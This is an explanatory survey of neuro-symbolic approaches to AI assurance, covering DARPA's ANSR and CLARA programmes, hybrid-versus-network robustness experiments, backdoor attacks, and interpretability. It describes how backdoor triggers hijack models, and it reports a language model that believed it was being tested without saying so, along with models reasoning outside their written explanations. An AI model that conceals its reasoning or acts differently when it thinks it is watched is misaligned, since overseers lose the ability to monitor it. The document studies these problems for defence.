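The hybrid system *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, November 2026) automates engineering simulations, space monitoring and similar work. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits, and validated physics software makes the final decision. Without the symbolic rules, one score fell from 98 to 85 percent.

The score measures boundary-layer capture, or how well a simulation grid covers the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's surface, though the paper at one point calls the decline a drop in compliance. The team tested 312 aircraft surfaces and averaged the results over three repetitions. Removing learned parts lowered the score more, by 23 points without the learned representations and by 18 without the learned planning. On a space-monitoring task, the F1 score fell by 0.06 without the rules, 0.04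 without the learned representations and 0.08 without the learned planning.

The figures come from an earlier paper by the same team and an older grid generator, so they don't describe the current system. They are evidence that explicit rules improved the quality of the output, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions the rules blocked. Applying these rules was also easier than guarding a car's actions, because it involved checking numbers with stated units and limits, not determining whether a shape in an image was a person.

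## Whether systems should be built so they can be inspected

Explicit rules improved GURU's output, but the usual case for explicit parts is that people can inspect them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Testing alone can't support very low failure rates, so engineers need other reasons to believe that a system is safe.
2. To have such reasons, they must understand how the system reaches its decisions.
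3. They can read explicit rules, prove things about them, edit one without retraining the rest, and trace a past decision to the rules behind it.
4. They can do little of this with the weights of a neural network.
5. Critical decisions should therefore pass through explicit parts.

The claim about testing is sound. The claim about understanding has an exception, because a simple guard can prevent some kinds of harm even if nobody understands the rest of the system. The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a decision can follow a readable rule and still depend on facts supplied by an unreadable network.

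In *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue at length that systems should be built so they can be inspected. They object that current governance standards mostly cover whether a company has risk-management processes, not how the system makes individual decisions. They also distrust explanations produced by fitting a simpler model to a network's prediction after the fact, since the simpler model may not match what the network computed. They want auditors to be able to prove that a system obeys a rule, reconstruct how it reached a decision, and correct it without full retraining. Their search found 150 papers that met its criteria, which required each paper to propose or evaluate a neuro-symbolic design for one of these purposes, so the survey can show what such designs offer but not that other designs do worse.

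### The ANSR programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, built a programme on the related hypothesis that hybrids that can learn and reason with symbols should be more robust, cope better with new situations and provide evidence for assurance. In *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), DARPA bases this hypothesis on the view that several weaknesses of machine learning arise because networks can't take in background knowledge and treat each input as unrelated to the others.

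The planned demonstration was a surveillance mission in a crowded city. An autonomous system, such as a drone, would find its own way around, distinguish friendly, hostile and neutral people, and build a picture of the area. The plan had three phases over four years, beginning in January 2023. The first used simulations, some of which assumed perfect perception, and the last was to end with live exercises.

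DARPA's two numerical goals were to improve tenfold on existing baselines and to lose less than 5 percent of performance when a hostile test team changed the scene, for instance by altering how people and vehicles moved. According to the announcement, baseline accuracy for recognising objects was about 60 percent with a moderate amount of training data. Accuracy can't rise tenfold from there, so the first goal presumably meant cutting errors from about 40 percent to about 4 percent, a large advance that would still leave one object in 25 misidentified.

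DARPA's *ANSR* page states the hypothesis but not whether the programme met its goals. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) lists about $47 million of funding over four budget years. Annual funding falls from $19 million to $4 million in 2026, which the article attributes to a budget reorganisation and, probably, the programme nearing its end.

The evidence for the hypothesis is piecemeal. DARPA's announcement cited two earlier studies, one in which a hybrid avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment and one in which symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of object positions. SRI's figures for partly hidden objects predate the programme's planned start. Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, a short project description, predicts that hybrids will be easier to verify and safer, but adds that such claims "have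 not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples".

### CLARA's targets

DARPA opened a second programme, CLARA, in February 2026. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability", which is narrower than a bound on harmful failures. The programme's targets are unusually specific:

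| Aspect | Target |
|---|---|
| Proof | Full verifiability through automatic proofs, with no more errors than the best existing system |
| Explanation | Logical steps arranged in levels, with an "unfolding expansion" of at most 10 |
| Computing time | Polynomial in the size of the knowledge, at first for answering questions and later for training too |
| Reliability | More correct decisions than a conventionally built system, including on unusual cases |
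| Training | Less data than existing methods need for the same competence (second phase only) |

The explanation target probably means that each step expands into no more than ten smaller ones. A proof with a million elementary steps would then need at least six levels. In a well-balanced proof of that size, a reader who doubts one point could reach the elementary steps by reading about sixty lines. The reader would have checked only that path and would rely on a program to check the others.

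The computing-time target rules out methods whose running time doubles with every added fact. Grosof gives an example with 600 yes-or-no statements. A full table of their joint probabilities has 2^600 entries, more than 10^180. If the statements fall into 60 groups of ten, and the groups are independent, the tables need only

60 × 2^10 = 61,440 entries

The reduction in computation depends on the groups being independent. One potential applicant asked whether learning the groups from data would bring back the original difficulty. DARPA replies in its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that learning this structure is one of the programme's technical challenges but need not make the computation intractable.

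Proposals were due in April 2026 and the first phase lasts fifteen months, so its final results can't arrive before the second half of 2027.

### A bank regulation and a school bus

Grosof's example of a good explanation comes from a 2015 pilot on Regulation W, a Federal Reserve rule that restricts transactions between a bank and its affiliates. The program answered compliance questions and gave a proof of each answer. A compliance officer with no training in logic could follow the proof, and an engineer could debug it line by line. Grosof estimates that the program was about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual work of the time, cost about a millionth as much per additional case, and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms.

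These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the comparison is with people, not with a learned model. The task also suits explicit reasoning very well because the regulation is already a set of rules. A bank can look up who owns a company, so identifying an affiliate doesn't require perception.

Grosof's military example is a harder case, in which a targeting system should not select a target too close to a school bus. A potential applicant asked how likely it must be that terrorists are using a school before the system could allow a school bus within the target area. DARPA answered that CLARA is about inferences that come with probabilities and information about those probabilities, such as upper and lower bounds. That would help whoever makes the decision, but it doesn't answer the question. A proof can show that the system applied a threshold correctly, but people still have to choose the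 threshold.

The same document does not specify how a network's outputs acquire the meanings of the logical symbols, saying only that research teams "could" address this. A team might therefore meet the proof target with a system that mislabels a school bus and then reasons flawlessly from the wrong label.

### Added reasoning tools and compulsory checks

DARPA's *CLARA* page describes the AI industry's usual approach, adding specialised reasoning tools to a large language model, as a limited way to provide assurance. In its answers to applicants, the agency explains that a learned model with an added tool typically sends requests to an outside reasoning program, whereas DARPA wants logic to carry out the learning and inference inside the model.

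People need to be able to check a system's conclusions, however capable the system is, and explicit logic helps them do so. Mathematicians already check proofs this way with Lean. This is a better reason for wanting explicit logic than one part of Grosof's case, which rests on 2025 research that questioned whether language models really reason. That research is poor support in late 2026, because such models have proved conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

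But Lean is an outside tool, so some of the best-assured machine reasoning so far has come from an arrangement much like the one DARPA criticises. Whether the system can act without the check seems to matter more. A language model that controls when to consult a rule engine and how to use the reply may skip the check in just the case where it is wrong. It cannot skip the check if the brakes stay on until the rule engine has approved the plan. Building logic into the model might still reduce the training data it needs or make its knowledge easier to update, but a compulsory outside check could provide as much assurance wherever someone can state the required conclusion formally.

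### Hybrids and plain networks with the same perception

If explicit reasoning makes a system more robust, a hybrid should do better than a plain network with the same perception. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, tested this with Scallop, a logic language that lets the network learn from errors in the final answer. For each task, they built two systems on the same kind of underlying network. The hybrid added rules, while the plain system added learned layers instead. They measured the accuracy of both on normal inputs and on inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes.

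The table uses the most accurate hybrid for each task. Accuracies under attack are calculated from the share of accuracy lost, as reported in the paper. Attack strength varied between tasks, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Task | Network, normal | Hybrid, normal | Network, attacked | Hybrid, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add five handwritten digits | 28.3% | 96.8% | 0.3% | 85.9% |
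| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 98.5% | 66.9% | 91.5% |
| Classify small photographs | 77.2% | 71.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% | 85.0% | 34.5% | 18.2% |
| Trace a path between dots | 72.6% | 73.4% | 20.8% | 0.7% |
| Recognise spoken words | 86.2% | 87.7% | 29.0% | 13.2% |

The hybrids were much better at arithmetic and counting. A plain network has to learn addition from examples, and some totals are very rare. If all digits are equally common, five digits total 45 only once in 100,000 times. The hybrid is given the rule for addition, so it only has to learn to read the digits. On sums of three digits, with 5 percent of the training data, the hybrid scored 92 percent and the plain network 18 percent.

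In the other tasks, the rules mostly linked features to categories, and the benefits largely disappeared. For the photographs, the researchers chose eleven concepts that together distinguish ten classes. Planes and ships share "is transportation" but differ in "has wheels", so the network has to identify wheels even when a plane's wheels are retracted. The hybrid was about six points less accurate than the network, and eleven points less accurate with 5 percent of the data. The speech hybrids were easier to attack, but the one that considered the largest number of possible explanations narrowed the accuracy gap between well-represented and under-represented speakers from 6.5 to 2.6 points.

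The path task is the most informative about inspection. The hybrid was supposed to mark the dots and line segments in each image and then reason about whether they connect. When the researchers plotted its marks, they found that it had learned a reasoning shortcut, switching a single dot on or off in the same region of every image. It was as accurate as the plain network on normal images, so anyone who looked only at accuracy might have chosen it. The attack removed almost all of that accuracy.

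The explicit symbols made the shortcut easy to see but did not prevent it. One task is not enough to establish that the shortcut caused the fragility. Richards and colleagues classed the hybrids as more interpretable because they produce intermediate symbols, but did not measure whether people understood the hybrids better.

In a later report from the same laboratory, *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence*, Ly, Richards and colleagues (2025) at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested hybrid systems on classifying aircraft in two image collections. The hybrids scored 89.7 and 91.1 percent, against 92.1 and 92.5 percent for standard networks, so they made about 30 percent more mistakes on the first collection and 19 percent more on the second. However, an analyst could trace a hybrid's wrong classification to the attribute it had misread, and engineers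 could collect more examples of that attribute. This may be a good tradeoff while a system is in development or has an independent backup, but it is much less attractive if every extra mistake affects a vehicle's braking.

### Which wrong answers the rules can block

In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with part of the training data so that the model behaves normally until a hidden signal appears in its input, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, tested whether rules prevent this by comparing DeepProbLog hybrids with plain networks that had the same image-processing part, data and training procedure. They used four tasks and four kinds of attack, and repeated each experiment five times.

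In the multiplication task, the system reads one handwritten digit and multiplies it by a number from 0 to 9 that the attacker can't alter. In the driving task, it chooses actions from computer-generated street scenes. For one of the attacks, the average success rates were:

| Answer the attacker wants | Plain network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication: 13 | 59.9% | 0% |
| Multiplication: 24 | 80.7% | 10.0% |
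| Multiplication: 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Driving: forward | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Driving: stop | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Driving: forward and stop together | 99.7% | 0% |

No two single digits multiply to 13, so the rules can never produce that answer. To get 24, the attacker has to make the system misread the digit as 3, 4, 6 or 8, and each of these works with only one of the ten possible partners. Misreading the digit as 0 gives 0 every time. Corallo and colleagues call the resulting limit reachability:

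R(y) = max over z of P(K(z, c) = y)

Here y is the answer the attacker wants, z is the concept that perception outputs, c is the trusted information, and K(z, c) is the answer the rules produce. The probability is over the values of c that occur in the data. If the hidden signal always produces the same concept, the attack's success rate can't exceed R(y), which is about 0.1 for y = 24 and exactly 1 for y = 0. Designers can calculate R(y) before training anything.

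The driving rules gave almost no useful protection. All the concepts come from a single image that the attacker controls, so the attacker can produce any action the rules allow. The rules blocked only "forward and stop", which no car could carry out. When the attacker wanted any wrong action, rather than a specific one, the same attack succeeded 95.7 percent of the time against the hybrid and 94.6 percent against the plain network. The researchers also found that the hybrid's perception had learned the hidden signal just as the plain network had. Where the rules helped, they stopped the corrupted concept from leading to the attacker's answer.

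Corallo and colleagues suggest giving such systems more trusted information. In the stopping example, traffic lights could broadcast their state by radio. If the light is red in 80 percent of the scenes where the car should stop, a hidden signal in the camera image could make the system output "go" in at most the other 20 percent. In those scenes, a pedestrian is the only reason to stop, so the remaining risk would fall on pedestrians who cross while the light is not red.

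### Information and cases that explicit parts miss

A list of concepts also leaves out information. Someone at the kerb may be looking at a phone or waving the car through, but if the interface carries only the label "pedestrian", the planner can't take either into account. A network that maps pixels directly to steering and braking might learn to use such clues. Engineers can add concepts, but each one needs a definition, labelled examples and tests.

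They could also let a second network use the whole image, but only to add caution, such as by slowing down near the person with the phone. It could never cancel a stop that the rules require. Its mistakes would then cause unnecessary braking, which has its own risks, but could not remove the protection the rules provide.

Written rules can also fail in unforeseen cases, as DARPA acknowledges in its ANSR announcement. Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common-sense knowledge, has millions of concepts and tens of millions of rules but is still inadequate for many real tasks. A safety rule, however, can need far less knowledge than a general assistant. "Don't drive into a solid object" covers a fallen tree, a sofa and an overturned truck without naming any of them, as long as the sensors detect that something is there.

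Machines can also write the rules. CLARA's applicants may not assume that someone will supply their rules, and Ly and colleagues built software that generates the links between attributes and classes from plain-language descriptions. This saves labour, but no team could read ten million machine-written rules to check that they were all true, even though the rules would be explicit and a solver could search them for contradictions.

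### When a direct network might drive better

Explicit concepts may also make a car drive worse than one controlled by a network trained end to end, from sensor data to controls. In the matched experiments, the loss ranged from none to moderate. In Corallo and colleagues' driving task, both designs were right in about 83 percent of unaltered scenes. The aircraft hybrids lost one or two points, and the photograph hybrids lost about six. All these tasks are tiny compared with driving in a city, and an end-to-end network trained on vastly more data might benefit more from learning its own internal representation.

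If it did, insisting on a readable system could cost lives, and being able to explain each crash afterwards would be poor compensation. The difficulty is finding out. Suppose one design causes one death per billion miles and the other two. After n billion miles with each, the expected difference is n deaths, with a typical random variation of about √(3n). For the difference to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 1.96 times that variation, we need

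n ≥ 1.96² × 3 ≈ 11.5

so each fleet would have to drive about 11.5 billion miles. Minor crashes are more common and would show a difference sooner, but a design that has fewer scrapes does not necessarily have fewer fatal accidents. Before launch, a company has to rely partly on arguments about the design, and readable parts make those arguments easier to construct and to criticise. For the same reason, the company couldn't show from a short period of driving that the readable design was safer.

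A system can also be trained end to end and still have explicit concepts to inspect. Richards and colleagues trained their hybrids end to end, passing errors in the answer back through the rules to the network. A driving company could train perception and planning together this way and keep explicit concepts between them. That might recover some performance, but training on decisions alone can also teach the system shortcuts, so the company would still need labels for the concepts that matter most.

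### Inspecting learned models from within

Explicit parts would matter less if researchers could understand how the networks work. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued a full account of its models by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and seven colleagues describe a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind during 2025.

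Lindsey notes that developers have been able to monitor a language model by reading the reasoning it writes out, but that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models. A model's written explanation may therefore omit what determined its answer, whereas a rule engine's proof contains every step the engine relied on.

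One partial remedy is to translate the model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One turns internal values into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the values from the description alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods.

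Such support is needed because the training favours descriptions that allow accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly require them to be true. In principle, a translator that consistently swapped "pedestrian" and "red light" would do equally well if the second copy had learned the same swap. Such a swap is less likely here than in a concept extractor trained from scratch, because both copies start out using words in their ordinary senses. Lindsey considers translation into text promising, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on it. However, such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

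In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic about understanding the mechanisms themselves. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model, InceptionV1, made sense to them. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in that model's design. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata's wider conclusion, that networks in general are legible, is a working hypothesis.

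If that hypothesis is right, engineers could search a driving network for neurons that respond to people and check which parts of an image activate them. This might expose a shortcut before it caused an accident. They could also connect such a neuron to an explicit braking rule, so that it served as a concept extractor. They would then need to know how often the neuron stays inactive when someone is in the road, which they can't infer from what usually activates it.
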